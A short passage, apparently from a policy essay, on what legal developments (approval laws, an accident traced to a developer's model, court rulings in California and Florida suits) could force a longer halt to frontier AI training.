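Two developments would make a longer halt much more plausible. One is a law that requires approval before training or forbids unreasonably dangerous models, and lets outsiders sue to enforce it. The other is a serious accident that plaintiffs could trace to a particular developer's model, because they would then have evidence of harm rather than a disputed forecast. Such an accident might also lead the government to act first, as it did with Fable 5.

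The early signs would be routine rulings. The California judge might refuse to dismiss the nonprofits' suit and allow discovery into the companies' safety tests, or the Florida judge might grant the part of the state's motion that concerns new models. Neither ruling would stop five developers. If an appeals court refused to suspend an order against training, that would be a much stronger sign, because developers would have to obey the order while they appealed.
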